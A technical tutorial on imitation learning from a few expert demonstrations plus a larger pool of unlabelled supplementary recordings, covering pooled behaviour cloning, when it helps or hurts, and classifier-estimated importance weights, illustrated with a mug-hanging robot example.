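# Imitation learning with supplementary datasets: when extra data helps and how to use it

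## The problem: few expert demonstrations and a larger pool of other data

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert who already does it well. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "expert" to mean one person, several people or another program. Engineers have used imitation learning for self-driving cars, robots and game-playing programs. It is appealing because good behaviour is often easy to demonstrate even when it is hard to score. In reinforcement learning, the main alternative, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to write that reward down. Skilled people's time is expensive, so good recordings tend to be few, while mediocre recordings of the same machine pile up as a by-product of ordinary work. Imitation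 learning with supplementary data is an attempt to learn from the mediocre recordings too.

Suppose a robot arm has to hang mugs on a rack, and a skilled operator has recorded 10 good demonstrations. The laboratory also has 1,000 other recordings of the same arm, including failed runs of older controllers, practice sessions by new staff, and probably some clean successes, but nobody noted which are which.

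Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the arm is in a state s (its joint angles, the position of the mug) and takes an action a (a motor command). The transition function, or dynamics, determines the next state from s and a, possibly with some randomness. An episode lasts H steps, called the horizon, say 200 for the mugs. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step also has a reward between 0 and 1 that is hidden from the learner. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, so here it lies between 0 and 200. The imitation gap is the expert's expected return minus the learned policy's.

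We will also need the state-action distribution d^π(s,a), which is how often policy π visits state s and takes action a there. Expected return is the sum over all state-action pairs of reward times frequency, so two policies with the same state-action distribution earn the same expected return under any reward. A learner that does not know the reward can therefore match the expert's return by matching the expert's state-action distribution.

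### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning (BC) treats imitation as ordinary prediction: given the state, predict the expert's action. With D_E for the expert data and N_E for the number of expert trajectories (10 for the arm), the objective is

minimise over π: the average of −log π(a|s) over all pairs (s,a) in D_E.

*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this in the tabular case, where the states are few enough to list. In a state that occurs in the demonstrations, the policy copies the expert's actions in the recorded proportions. In any other state, it picks an action uniformly at random.

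Suppose all 10 demonstrations show the gripper approaching the mug from above, and the trained arm drifts two centimetres to the left. It may now be in a state that no recording contains, so the policy picks an action at random. A wrong action moves the arm further from anything the operator did, and the next pick is no better. This is the compounding error problem. A neural network will interpolate instead of picking at random, but nothing in its training data corrects the interpolation.

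Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, show with simple arithmetic how these errors add up. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step and, in the worst case, loses every step from its first error onward. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining H−t+1 steps, so the expected loss, summed over t, is at most of order H²ε. With ε at one in a thousand, the arm loses about 19 of its 200 steps on average. If the task took 400 steps, it would lose about 70, nearly four times as many for twice the horizon.

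In the tabular case with a deterministic expert, a cloned policy errs only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. A state that the expert visits with probability p at a given step is missing from all N_E demonstrations at that step with probability (1−p)^N_E. In expectation, it adds at most p(1−p)^N_E to ε, which is never more than 1/N_E, so the expected ε is at most |S|/N_E. Multiplying by H² gives the standard bound that the imitation gap of BC is at most |S|H²/N_E, up to a constant. The gap also never exceeds H, the maximum total reward.

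Rajaraman and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For any algorithm there is a task on which its gap is of order |S|H²/N_E, even if the algorithm can run N_E episodes itself and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches. This is because in a state no one has visited, the learner knows neither the expert's action nor what its own actions would lead to. These bounds describe worst-case scaling and are poor forecasts of actual performance. For the mug robot, the bound drops below the trivial value H only when N_E exceeds roughly |S|H, which is far more than 10 demonstrations.

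*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traced the H² to an assumption in the older analysis, that the policy is a separate table for every time step, so what the learner picks up at step 5 doesn't help at step 6. Almost all modern systems instead use one network for all steps. For such policies and a deterministic expert, the paper showed that BC with the logarithmic loss (the objective above) has a gap of order R·log|Π|/N_E, where R is the largest possible return and Π is the set of policies the learner chooses from, which must contain the expert's. If reward can arrive at every step, then R = H and the gap grows linearly with the horizon. If the only reward is a single point for a mug on the rack, the gap doesn't depend on the horizon. With separate tables, log|Π| also grows with H, so the gap is again quadratic when R = H, in agreement with the older analysis.

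Foster and colleagues base their proof on the probability that learner and expert disagree anywhere in an episode. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert chooses the actions, so moving from the expert's states to the learner's adds no error. They also trained clones for a simulated walker and for the Atari game BeamRider at several horizons. With rewards rescaled for length, the gap between expert and clone stayed flat as the horizon grew for the walker and shrank slightly in BeamRider. However, if the expert's policy is stochastic and reward arrives at every step, the number of demonstrations still has to grow with H² in the worst case, with or without a shared network.

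Robots raise a further difficulty because motor commands are real numbers, which a prediction never matches exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs tasks that look harmless, with a smooth deterministic expert and dynamics in which disturbances die out. It proves that any smooth, simple imitator can still make errors in execution that exceed its training error by a factor exponential in H. If the dynamics are unstable, the exponential factor applies to every algorithm that learns from the expert's trajectories alone. These are worst cases too, since the simulated walker also has continuous actions and its clones did fine. The paper also finds that plain cloning avoids the problem when the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out, which bears directly on the 1,000 recordings.

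*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) turns this into advice. If the system is stable on its own, it is enough to predict short sequences of actions and execute them without feedback, a practice called action chunking. If it is not, the data has to change, and adding noise to the expert's actions during recording is enough. Recordings from slightly off the expert's path can therefore be more useful than additional perfect ones. However, the guarantee depends on the expert's corrections, which noisy expert recordings still contain, so it does not extend to arbitrary existing data such as a novice's attempts.

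### Adversarial imitation and why it needs the environment

Cloning looks at one decision at a time. Adversarial imitation compares overall behaviour, and its usual objective, as Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state it, is a game between a policy and a reward function:

min over π, max over r: V_r(π^E) − V_r(π)

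where π^E is the expert's policy, V_r(π) is the expected return of π under reward r, and r ranges over a set of candidate reward functions. The maximising side looks for a reward under which the expert beats the learner by as much as possible. The minimising side changes the policy to close that gap. Since return is reward times frequency, the difference equals the sum of (d^E(s,a) − d^π(s,a))·r(s,a) over all pairs, where d^E is the expert's state-action distribution. The best r is therefore high where the expert goes more often than the learner and low where the learner strays. An arm that has drifted left now earns more by coming back, and cloning offers no such incentive. If no candidate reward can separate the two policies, then as far as the candidates can measure, their state-action distributions are the same.

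Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, made the game practical for large neural networks. Their method, GAIL, replaces the reward with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. Each round runs the current policy in the environment, updates the discriminator on the new trajectories, and then improves the policy with a reinforcement learning step.

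Ten demonstrations are enough for some estimate of V_r(π^E), but V_r(π) is harder to estimate because it depends on which states π visits, and a half-trained policy visits states that the expert never showed. Estimating it requires running the policy, for example on a robot arm, or knowing the dynamics well enough to compute the result. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues used a known transition function to lower the bound from |S|H²/N_E to |S|H^(3/2)/N_E. Their algorithm copies the expert in every state that one half of the demonstrations covers. In other states, it picks actions so that the policy's visit frequencies match those in the other half.

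Li, Zhou and Zhang reach a similar conclusion through lower bounds: demonstrations help the learner estimate the reward, and it learns the transitions through interaction. Without interaction or known dynamics, cloning is already optimal in the worst case, and Li, Xu and colleagues add that offline versions of adversarial imitation do no better than cloning. With only 10 demonstrations and no access to the arm, improving on cloning's worst-case performance therefore requires another source of information, and the 1,000 recordings are already available.

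### What the extra recordings are

The supplementary data D_S consists of N_S trajectories without reward labels, collected by another policy or a mixture of several. The setting took its present form in 2022 with two papers. *DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2022) matched the expert's long-run behaviour while penalising departures from the pooled data. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) introduced DWBC, which uses a discriminator's output to weight each sample in the cloning loss. Earlier methods for imperfect demonstrations needed human confidence scores, interaction with the environment, a pool made up mostly of expert data, or a computationally intensive extra stage of reward learning and reinforcement learning.

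The motive is much the same today. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that robot policies can break down outside the conditions of their demonstrations, and that curating near-optimal demonstrations for every task is laborious.

The other data can come from quite different sources. A replay buffer is the log of everything a reinforcement learning agent did during training, so it ranges from poor early attempts to nearly expert behavior. Li, Xu and colleagues use one as a test set. Novice demonstrations come from people or controllers that are not very good at the task. Researchers often simulate them. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), an early checkpoint of a trained policy stands in for the novice and the final checkpoint for the expert, and at least half of the demonstrations are suboptimal.

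Corrupted action labels are harder to deal with. Li, Xu and colleagues built a second test set, "noisy expert", from clean expert-style trajectories plus counterparts that visit the expert's states but have noise added to the actions. The last kind of data has no recorded actions, such as a video of a person hanging mugs. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call these records observations to distinguish them from demonstrations.

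The amount of expert behaviour in the pool matters at least as much as the kind of data, and benchmark designers usually include some on purpose. The test sets in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) have typical proportions. For simulated locomotion, they combine a million transitions from random or half-trained policies with either 200 expert trajectories of 1,000 steps each, about 17% of the total, or only 30, about 3%. Two of the mixtures contain no expert trajectories. The code that Xu and colleagues released includes a setting with one labelled expert trajectory and a pool of 200 expert and 2,000 random ones. Doing well in that setting shows that a method can find expert trajectories that were deliberately mixed in, but not that the laboratory's own data contains any.

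Extra recordings can supply two things. The first is more examples of expert-like actions. If 50 of the 1,000 mug recordings are clean successes, the learner could in principle have 60 demonstrations instead of 10, and by the bounds above the gap would shrink about sixfold. Picking out those 50 is difficult, and most methods do it by training a classifier on the 10 known good recordings.

Supplementary data can also show how the environment responds. Each step of a recording is a triple of state, action and next state, which is a valid measurement of the dynamics even if the action was a poor one. A recording of a novice knocking a mug off the table is a bad example to copy, but it still shows what happens to a mug when the gripper hits it from the side. With enough such data, a learner can estimate the transition function, or learn which actions lead back to the states in the demonstrations,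 and so recover part of what adversarial imitation gets from interaction.

The kinds of data differ in whether they provide examples of good actions, information about the dynamics, or both. A replay buffer can provide both. Novice recordings mainly provide information about the dynamics, plus whatever the novice happened to do right. Data with corrupted action labels still describes the dynamics correctly if the robot arm executed the noisy actions, but if the noise is only in the log, the data is wrong about the dynamics as well. Records without actions provide neither directly. They show which states a competent agent visits, and the learner has to infer the missing actions from other recordings that include them.

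*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) divides earlier work along roughly the same line, into methods that reweight or clean the mixed data before behavioral cloning and methods that recover a reward or a world model from it.

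## When simply pooling the two datasets helps and when it hurts

The simplest way to use the 1,000 extra recordings is to add them to the operator's 10 and run behaviour cloning on everything. This is pooled cloning, or NBCU in the literature (naive behaviour cloning on the union dataset). The objective is the same as before, except that it now averages over the union data D_U, so a novice's sample counts as much as the operator's. In the tabular case, the policy again picks each action in a given state with the same frequency as in the pooled data.

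### Cloning the average recording

Let η be the expert's share of the trajectories in the pool (about 1% for the mug robot) and N_tot the total number of trajectories. V_E is the expected return of the expert, and V_S that of whoever collected the supplementary data. Li and colleagues start from the fact that some single policy has exactly the same state-action distribution as the pool. This policy therefore earns ηV_E + (1−η)V_S, the average return of the recordings. Pooled cloning is ordinary cloning of that average policy, and its imitation gap is at most about

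(1−η)(V_E − V_S) + |S|H² log(N_tot)/N_tot.

The N_tot term is cloning's usual sampling error, which goes to zero as the pool grows. It has an extra logarithm because the average policy is stochastic even if the expert is not. The V_E − V_S term stays, because more recordings in the same proportions only make the clone a more precise copy of the same average policy. If the operator always hangs the mug and 30% of the other recordings succeed, a pooled clone with unlimited data succeeds about 31% of the time.

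In an example task with one state and one step, action a earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. The expert data has 10 samples, all of them a, and the supplementary data has 40, half of them a. The pool contains a in 30 of 50 samples, so the pooled clone picks a with probability 0.6 and earns 0.4 less than the expert on average. This matches the formula, since (1−η)(V_E − V_S) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the supplementary data never contains a, the probability drops to 10/50 = 0.2 and the loss rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Cloning only the 10 expert samples loses nothing in either case.

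Ten times as much of both kinds of data leaves the 0.6 unchanged, but ten times as much supplementary data alone lowers it to 210/410, or about 0.51, because η shrinks. These losses assume that the robot samples its action from the policy. A robot that always executes the most likely action loses nothing in the version with 0.6 and everything in the version with 0.2.

The loss is unavoidable in the worst case. Li and colleagues construct a task in which the state never changes during an episode. The expert always takes an action with reward 1, and the other policy always takes one with reward 0. The policy cloned from the pooled data picks the right action a fraction η of the time at every step, so it earns about ηH, while the expert earns H. Once the pool has about as many trajectories as there are states, the gap between the expert and the clone is at least half of (1−η)(V_E − V_S), whatever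 η is.

Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound for cloning the expert alone is |S|H²/N_E. Since N_E = ηN_tot, pooling lowers this sampling error by (1−η)|S|H²/N_E, to η|S|H²/N_E, but adds an error of (1−η)(V_E − V_S). The factor 1−η cancels, so pooling has the smaller bound if V_E − V_S is less than |S|H²/N_E. The extra data therefore helps if the people who recorded it fall short of the expert by less than the expert-only clone would. The amount of extra data affects how much pooling helps or hurts, but not which of the two it does. Because this compares two upper bounds, it can't establish with certainty whether pooling will help a particular robot.

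### Where the harm comes from

Li and colleagues prove that pooling is safe in two situations. The first is when the supplementary policy is the same as the expert's. Every recording is then an expert demonstration, and the bound falls to |S|H²/N_tot. A replay buffer comes close to this if the agent learned quickly and spent most of its training near expert level. In their experiments with such a buffer, pooling did far better than cloning from the expert data alone. The second situation is when the supplementary policy differs from the expert's but performs about as well. V_E − V_S is then close to zero, so by the general bound pooling does almost no harm.

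Pooling is also safe if the other policy never visits a state that the expert visits. The bound is then |S|H²/N_E, the same as without the extra data, however bad that data is. This condition can't hold exactly in the theorem's setting, because all recordings begin from the same distribution of starting states, so each of the other policy's recordings begins in a state where the expert could also start. It can hold approximately for recordings that start somewhere else or diverge from the expert early.

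Both results follow from sorting the samples by state and action:

| | State the expert visits | State the expert does not visit |
|---|---|---|
| **Action the expert would take** | Helps | Makes little difference |
| **Some other action** | Hurts | Makes little difference |

A good action in an expert state serves as extra demonstration data. For example, if a novice approaches the mug from above, as the operator does, and closes the gripper at the right moment, that sample may cover a state that the 10 demonstrations missed.

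The harmful samples are those that pair an expert state with a different action, because a robot that is doing well will certainly reach that state, and the sample competes there with the correct action. In the one-state example, every sample with an action other than *a* is harmful in this way. Li and colleagues built their noisy-expert test set from such samples, and pooling scored slightly below expert-only cloning on it.

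Actions in states that the expert doesn't visit don't affect the bound, whether they are good or bad. The robot reaches such a state only after a mistake, and the bound already treats the rest of the episode as lost after a mistake. A recording of somebody fumbling with a mug on the floor therefore doesn't worsen the bound, because it changes the policy only when the mug is on the floor. For the same reason, the bound doesn't improve when the data includes a good action in an unfamiliar state, such as steering back after drifting two centimetres to the left. This is too pessimistic for a real robot, since a recovery can save the episode.

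Expert recordings with wrong action labels do more harm than recordings of a bad policy. *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the same work, considers recordings of the expert in which random actions have replaced the true labels. If these make up a share c of the pool, the part of the bound that never vanishes is of order cH². With c = 1% and the mug robot's 200 steps, genuine recordings of a hopeless policy would reduce the return by at most 1%, or 2 steps, because that policy leaves the expert's path and makes its later mistakes elsewhere. The mislabelled recordings put a random action at every step of the expert's path, so the clone errs with a probability of nearly 1% at each step. If every error is fatal, the expected loss compounds to about 114 of the 200 steps.

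### What changes with neural networks

The argument about the floor assumes that the policy is a table, where each sample changes only the row for its own state. Networks share parameters across states. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) studies a single policy learning several behaviours from one dataset, such as picking up an object and opening a drawer. If the behaviours are Gaussian, the best-fitting parameters are an average of each behaviour's own parameters, weighted by its share of the data. With 10 good recordings and 1,000 others, the others almost entirely determine that average, even if the two groups never share a state.

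Li and colleagues isolated the effect in an image classification test. Classification is imitation with a horizon of one step, in which the image is the state and the label is the action. They used one style of picture, such as paintings, as the expert data and five other styles as supplementary data, all with correct labels. The supplementary data therefore showed right actions in unfamiliar states, which the table lists as harmless. Pooling still lowered the average accuracy across the six styles slightly, from 84.1% to 83.6%. The drop was largest for paintings, from 90.1% to 88.3%.

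Bad actions have a larger effect. In another experiment, the same researchers gave simulated walking robots one labelled expert trajectory and a supplementary set of 10 expert and 10 random trajectories. The table below compares the returns of the pooled clone and the expert-only clone with the average return of all 21 trajectories. The tabular theory predicts that a pooled clone with plenty of data would match this average.

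| Robot | Expert | Expert-only clone | Average recording in the pool | Pooled clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,229 | 1,759 | about 2,600 | 4,316 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,115 | 931 | about 5,700 | −14 |
| Hopper | 3,589 | 2,468 | about 1,900 | 3,401 |
| Walker | 5,082 | 1,738 | about 2,700 | 1,189 |

According to the theory, pooling should help every robot except the Hopper, but this prediction was correct only for the Ant. Pooling helped the Hopper a great deal, hurt the Walker, and left the HalfCheetah almost motionless. The HalfCheetah plausibly failed because its random recordings stay close to the starting position, which the expert leaves at once. Most of the data near the start then consists of random actions, whose average is to do nothing. I know of no equally simple explanation for the Walker. With neural networks, then, the average quality of the pooled data is a poor predictor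 of whether pooling will help.

Pooling can also hurt when the demonstrators are all competent. In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) cloned policies from human recordings of a simulated arm placing a square nut on a rod. The recordings came from a public benchmark that labels two of the operators Better and two Worse. With 100 demonstrations and 100 seconds to finish, policies succeeded 57% of the time when trained only on Better data, 52% when trained only on Worse data, and 47% when trained on half of each. Under the tabular theory, the mixture would fall between the other two. Pooling data from the two Better operators also hurt. At 40 demonstrations, a policy trained on one of them had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on both.

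One possible explanation is that the demonstrations differ in speed. A Worse demonstration lasts almost twice as long as a Better one, so the same state is paired with a slow movement in one recording and a quick one in another. Neither movement is wrong, but the network has to fit both.

Another of Guo and colleagues' results matters more for a laboratory that already has its extra recordings. They added an equal number of Worse demonstrations to a Better set at four different sizes, and success rose every time. Within a 25-second limit, adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones helped about as much as adding 18 more Better ones. Mixing operators is therefore a poor use of a fixed recording budget, but adding leftover data can still be better than leaving it out. However, all four additions were one to one, while the mug laboratory's ratio is 100 to 1.

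Two sources conflict less if the policy can tell them apart. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (2025) trained robots to push an object across a table using a mix of real and simulated demonstrations. Simulated data helped a lot when real data was scarce. Performance plateaued as the simulated data grew, and more real data raised that plateau. Some visual difference between simulation and reality improved the results, and the best policies had learned to distinguish the two. In terms of the four cells, a network that recognises the simulator can treat a simulated state as a different state, so the simulated action no longer conflicts with the real one. Other methods can use such data better than plain pooling. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) treats the simulated data differently at different stages of generating an action. On the same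 kind of task, with 50 target demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones, all three of its variants beat the best plainly co-trained policy.

The expert data also has to be good enough for the extra data to help. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?*, fitted a humanoid robot with new cameras and grippers and trained it on a mix of new recordings and recordings from the old hardware. On a flower-insertion task, 4.3 hours of new data gave a 10% success rate, and adding 17 hours of old data left it at 10%. A different batch of 15.6 hours of new data gave 23.3% alone and 86.7% with the same old data added. On pen insertion, where new data alone gave 85%, adding old data raised the success rate to 93.3%.

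Wang and colleagues infer that old data doesn't help until the robot has partly learned the task from new data, helps most just above that threshold, and helps less near saturation. But the quality of the new data explains their results at least as well. The batch behind the 23.3% was not only larger but also cleaner, with better-trained operators and stricter filtering. On pen insertion, an early, unfiltered batch gave 56.7% alone, well above the supposed threshold, yet old data added only 8.3 points. A filtered batch gave 71.7% alone, and old data added 26.6 points. Under either explanation, if pooling doesn't help a weak set of demonstrations, it may be worth trying again once the demonstrations improve.

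### Checks before training

A few measurements on the data show which cells of the table the extra recordings fall into. These measurements take hours and don't require the robot.

To measure how much the states overlap, we can find the nearest expert state to each supplementary sample, using the same inputs that the policy will see. To decide how near is near enough, we can hold out one of the 10 demonstrations and measure how far its states lie from those of the other nine. Supplementary states within that distance of an expert state count as shared. If almost none are shared, the extra data can neither add many demonstrations in the expert's states nor directly contradict the existing ones. The remaining risk is that training on the extra data interferes with what the network learns from the expert, because both datasets update the same parameters.

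To check whether the two datasets agree on what to do in shared states, one can compare the action in each supplementary sample with the action in the nearest expert sample, and judge the difference against how much the demonstrations differ among themselves. The comparison should cover speed as well as direction. Li and colleagues show that if two policies disagree with probability at most ε in every state, their returns differ by at most the order of H²ε, where H is the number of steps in the task, so even rare disagreement can matter over a long task. The recorded actions should also be the ones the arm executed. If the logged action moves the gripper left but the next state has it further right, the label is wrong and the recording should be left out of the pool.

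Counting files can give a misleading expert share for a pooled dataset, so it is better to count training samples. In Guo and colleagues' half-and-half sets, the Worse demonstrations supplied 66% of the training sequences because they were slower. Sampling whole demonstrations with equal probability removed that imbalance, but the mixed set still needed about 14% more demonstrations than one would predict from its two halves.

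The share η is also easy to change. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.5 by drawing old and new data with equal probability, regardless of how many hours they had of each. In the one-state example, this raises the probability of the right action from 0.6 to 0.75. For the mug robot, it means sampling each of the operator's 10 recordings about 100 times as often as any other recording, and a network can easily memorise so few.

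## Estimating the distribution ratio with a classifier

Pooled cloning goes wrong where a novice's bad action in a familiar state counts as much as the operator's good one. A learner can avoid this by weighting each pooled sample by how expert-like it is. The weight with the clearest justification is the distribution ratio

w(s,a) = d^E(s,a) / d^U(s,a).

The ratio w(s,a) is above 1 for state-action pairs that are more common in the expert's behaviour than in the pool, and 0 for pairs that the expert never produces. Since d^U(s,a) · w(s,a) = d^E(s,a), an average over the pool weighted by w equals a plain average over the expert's behaviour, which is known as importance sampling. With exact weights, cloning the pool would be equivalent to cloning the expert with more samples. The learner has samples from both distributions but not their densities, so it has to estimate the ratio.

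### Why a classifier

Li and colleagues avoid the direct approach of estimating d^E and d^U separately and dividing, because densities are hard to estimate accurately in high dimensions. Suppose the mug robot's state and action together come to 20 numbers. If we cut the range of each into ten bins, there are 10^20 cells, but the pool has only 202,000 samples (1,010 recordings of 200 steps). Division then magnifies the errors. If a state-action pair has a true density of 0.001 in both datasets but we estimate 0.0002 for the pool, the estimated ratio is 5 instead of 1.

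A classifier only has to learn where the two datasets differ. The limits of the arm's joints, for example, affect both densities but cancel in the ratio. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a classifier to estimate a similar ratio, though for a different purpose. It uses a classifier rather than kernel density estimation or fitting the ratio directly because classifiers work better in high dimensions.

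The training objective treats expert samples as positives and pooled samples as negatives:

maximise over c: the average of log c(s,a) over D_E + the average of log(1 − c(s,a)) over D_U.

With unlimited data, each pair (s,a) contributes d^E log c + d^U log(1 − c). The derivative with respect to c is d^E/c − d^U/(1 − c), and setting it to zero gives

c(s,a) = d^E / (d^E + d^U), so that c / (1 − c) = d^E / d^U = w.

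Suppose a coin toss decides whether to draw a sample from the expert data or from the pool. Then c is the probability that a given sample came from the expert data, and w is the corresponding odds. If the network ends in a sigmoid, the sigmoid's input is log w.

The 10 demonstrations appear both as positives and inside the pool, because the denominator of w is the density of the whole pool, expert samples included. Kim and colleagues used this estimator in DemoDICE. *DexDICE* (2026) follows them and trains two such classifiers, one for each of two experts, to estimate two ratios against the same pool.

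### A worked example

In an example task with only three state-action pairs, pair 1 is the expert's usual move, pair 2 is a rarer expert move, and pair 3 is a mistake. The expert data makes up a fifth of the pool (η = 0.2), so d^U = 0.2·d^E + 0.8·d^S.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, d^E | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Supplementary, d^S | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pool, d^U | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
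| Classifier, c | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight, w = c/(1 − c) | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the pool's row by the weights gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which is the expert's distribution again.

A few heavily weighted samples give a noisier average than many equally weighted ones. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number of samples as (Σw)²/Σw². Because w averages 1 over the pool, this equals the number of pooled samples times 1/E_U[w²], where E_U is the average over the pool. Here E_U[w²] = 0.32 × 6.25 + 0.20 × 1 = 2.2, and 1/2.2 is 0.45, so a pool of 1,000 samples is equivalent to about 455 expert samples, compared with 200 in the expert data alone. The pool contains 520 samples of pairs 1 and 2, and their unequal weights reduce the effective number by 65.

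Exact weights never make the effective sample smaller than the expert data alone. E_U[w²] equals the average weight of an expert sample, and the next calculation shows that no weight exceeds 1/η, so the effective share is at least η. The share is exactly η when the supplementary data contains none of the expert's behavior.

### Choice of negatives and class balance

The pool contains the expert data, so d^U is at least η·d^E everywhere, and w is at most 1/η. This bound is 5 in the example and 101 for the mug robot, which has 10 demonstrations among 1,010 recordings.

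Some methods use only the supplementary data as negatives, so the classifier estimates u = d^E/d^S instead. In the example, u is 4, 1 and 0. The largest value of u over the pairs the expert visits is the coverage coefficient, which is 4 here but has no upper limit in general. If the supplementary data never contained pair 1, u would be infinite for that pair, while w would be 5. Using the pool as negatives is therefore the safer default. The two ratios rank samples identically, and someone who has already trained against the supplementary data can convert u to w without retraining, using w = u/(ηu + 1 − η).

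The cap also makes some estimation errors easy to detect, because any estimated w above 1/η must be wrong. Li and colleagues clip the ratio at 5 in their Atari experiments. Their supplementary dataset is four times the size of the expert dataset, so 1/η is exactly 5 and clipping changes only estimates above that limit.

Class imbalance need not change the learned policy. The objective above averages over each dataset separately, so the two classes have equal influence whatever their sizes. If the loss instead summed over all samples, with 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, the classifier's odds would shrink by a factor of five everywhere, from (2.5, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.2, 0). The same policy would still minimise the weighted loss, because every weight would be multiplied by the same constant.

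Class balance does matter when a method thresholds or clips c. A rule that keeps samples with c of at least 0.5 keeps pairs 1 and 2 under the balanced loss. Under the unbalanced loss, c is 0.33 for pair 1 and 0.17 for pair 2, so the rule discards everything. Yoon and Seo (2026) prove in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* that, with β supplementary samples for each expert sample, the boundary c = 0.5 moves from d^E = d^S to d^E = β·d^S. They treat this as a bias to correct, but it only rescales weights of the form c/(1 − c). However, their method clips c to between 0.01 and 0.99. At β = 100, an unbalanced classifier would give c = 0.0099 to a pair that is equally common in both datasets, and the clip would give that pair the same weight as the worst sample in the data. Drawing equal numbers of positives and negatives in each training batch fixes this, as does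 multiplying the odds by β afterwards.

### When the classifier memorises the demonstrations

The argument so far assumed unlimited data. With finite data, a classifier that is too flexible can remove any benefit from the supplementary data. Li and colleagues prove this for a classifier that is a lookup table with a separate entry for each pair. Let d̂^E and d̂^U be the frequencies in the recorded data. The best table has c = d̂^E/(d̂^E + d̂^U), so w = d̂^E/d̂^U, and the weighted loss uses d̂^U · w = d̂^E, which is behaviour cloning on the expert data alone. If a novice closes the gripper at the right moment in a position that none of the 10 demonstrations contains, then d̂^E = 0 for that pair and its weight is also 0, even though the extra data was supposed to contribute such samples.

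A large network can do the same thing, since real-valued states almost never repeat exactly and it can learn to recognise each demonstration individually. Suppose again that 50 of the 1,000 mug recordings are clean successes, just like the operator's 10, and that the rest look nothing like them. The correct weight is then 1,010/60, or about 17, for samples from those 50 recordings and the operator's 10, and 0 for the others. A memorising classifier gives a weight of 101 to samples from the operator's recordings and 0 to everything else, which reduces the effective sample from 60 recordings to 10.

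An effective sample no larger than the expert data is therefore a warning that the classifier may be memorising, but it may also mean that the pool contains nothing good. To tell which, you can move one of the 10 demonstrations from the positives to the pool. Its samples are expert-like by construction, so if their weights come out near zero while those of the other nine are near the cap, the classifier is memorising. The split has to be by whole recording, because consecutive steps are so alike that a held-out step would have near-copies among the positives.

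The general solution is to make the classifier smooth, so that similar samples receive similar scores. Li and colleagues prove that this can work when c depends on a fixed set of features and some linear rule on those features separates expert-like samples from the rest. Their example has four samples with two features each. The two expert samples are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A good supplementary sample is at (−½, 0), in the same direction as the second expert sample, and a bad one is at (0, −½). A lookup table would give these samples weights of 2, 2, 0 and 0, in that order. With the paper's trained parameters, the linear classifier gives about 2.7, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.6, so the good supplementary sample gets about twice the weight of the bad one.

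The bad sample still has a weight of 0.6, so the theorem also needs a threshold δ that removes samples with lower weights. In practice the researchers set δ to 0. The theorem also requires an inequality whose constants depend on the data, and the researchers admit that this is hard to check on a real problem.

With neural networks, the usual way to enforce smoothness is a gradient penalty. It adds a term to the classifier's loss:

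coefficient × average of (‖∇c(s,a)‖ − 1)²,

where ∇c is the gradient of the output with respect to the input state and action. The penalty discourages the steep cliffs that a network needs in order to isolate single samples. Li and colleagues measured its effect on their noisy-expert test, in which 5 of the 15 supplementary trajectories have random action labels. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%, weighted cloning scored 30% without the penalty, 64% with a coefficient of 1 and 57% with a coefficient of 10. Expert-only cloning scored 38%. Pure memorisation would have matched that 38%, so the unpenalised classifier must have been making other mistakes as well. DemoDICE improved too, from 31% to 40% and 49% at the same three settings, so the best coefficient depends on the method. It also depends on the units of the inputs, since a slope of 1 means something different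 in radians and in degrees. Li and colleagues normalise the states first.

Early stopping also addresses this problem. A classifier that has learned nothing outputs 0.5 for every sample, which makes every weight 1 and gives pooled cloning, while one that has memorised the data reproduces expert-only cloning. The useful weights lie between these extremes. The loss on the held-out demonstration is a reasonable guide to when to stop, since it falls while the classifier is learning general differences and rises once it starts to memorise.

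Camera images make memorisation easier, because they are full of irrelevant detail. If the operator recorded all 10 demonstrations on one afternoon, the classifier can separate the datasets by the light from the window. Li and colleagues found that on Atari games a classifier with its own image network did worse than one built on the policy network's features, and they suspect that the separate network was fitting the background. The classifier worked best with one hidden layer when the supplementary data came from a replay buffer and with three when the data had corrupted labels, and they have no explanation for this difference.

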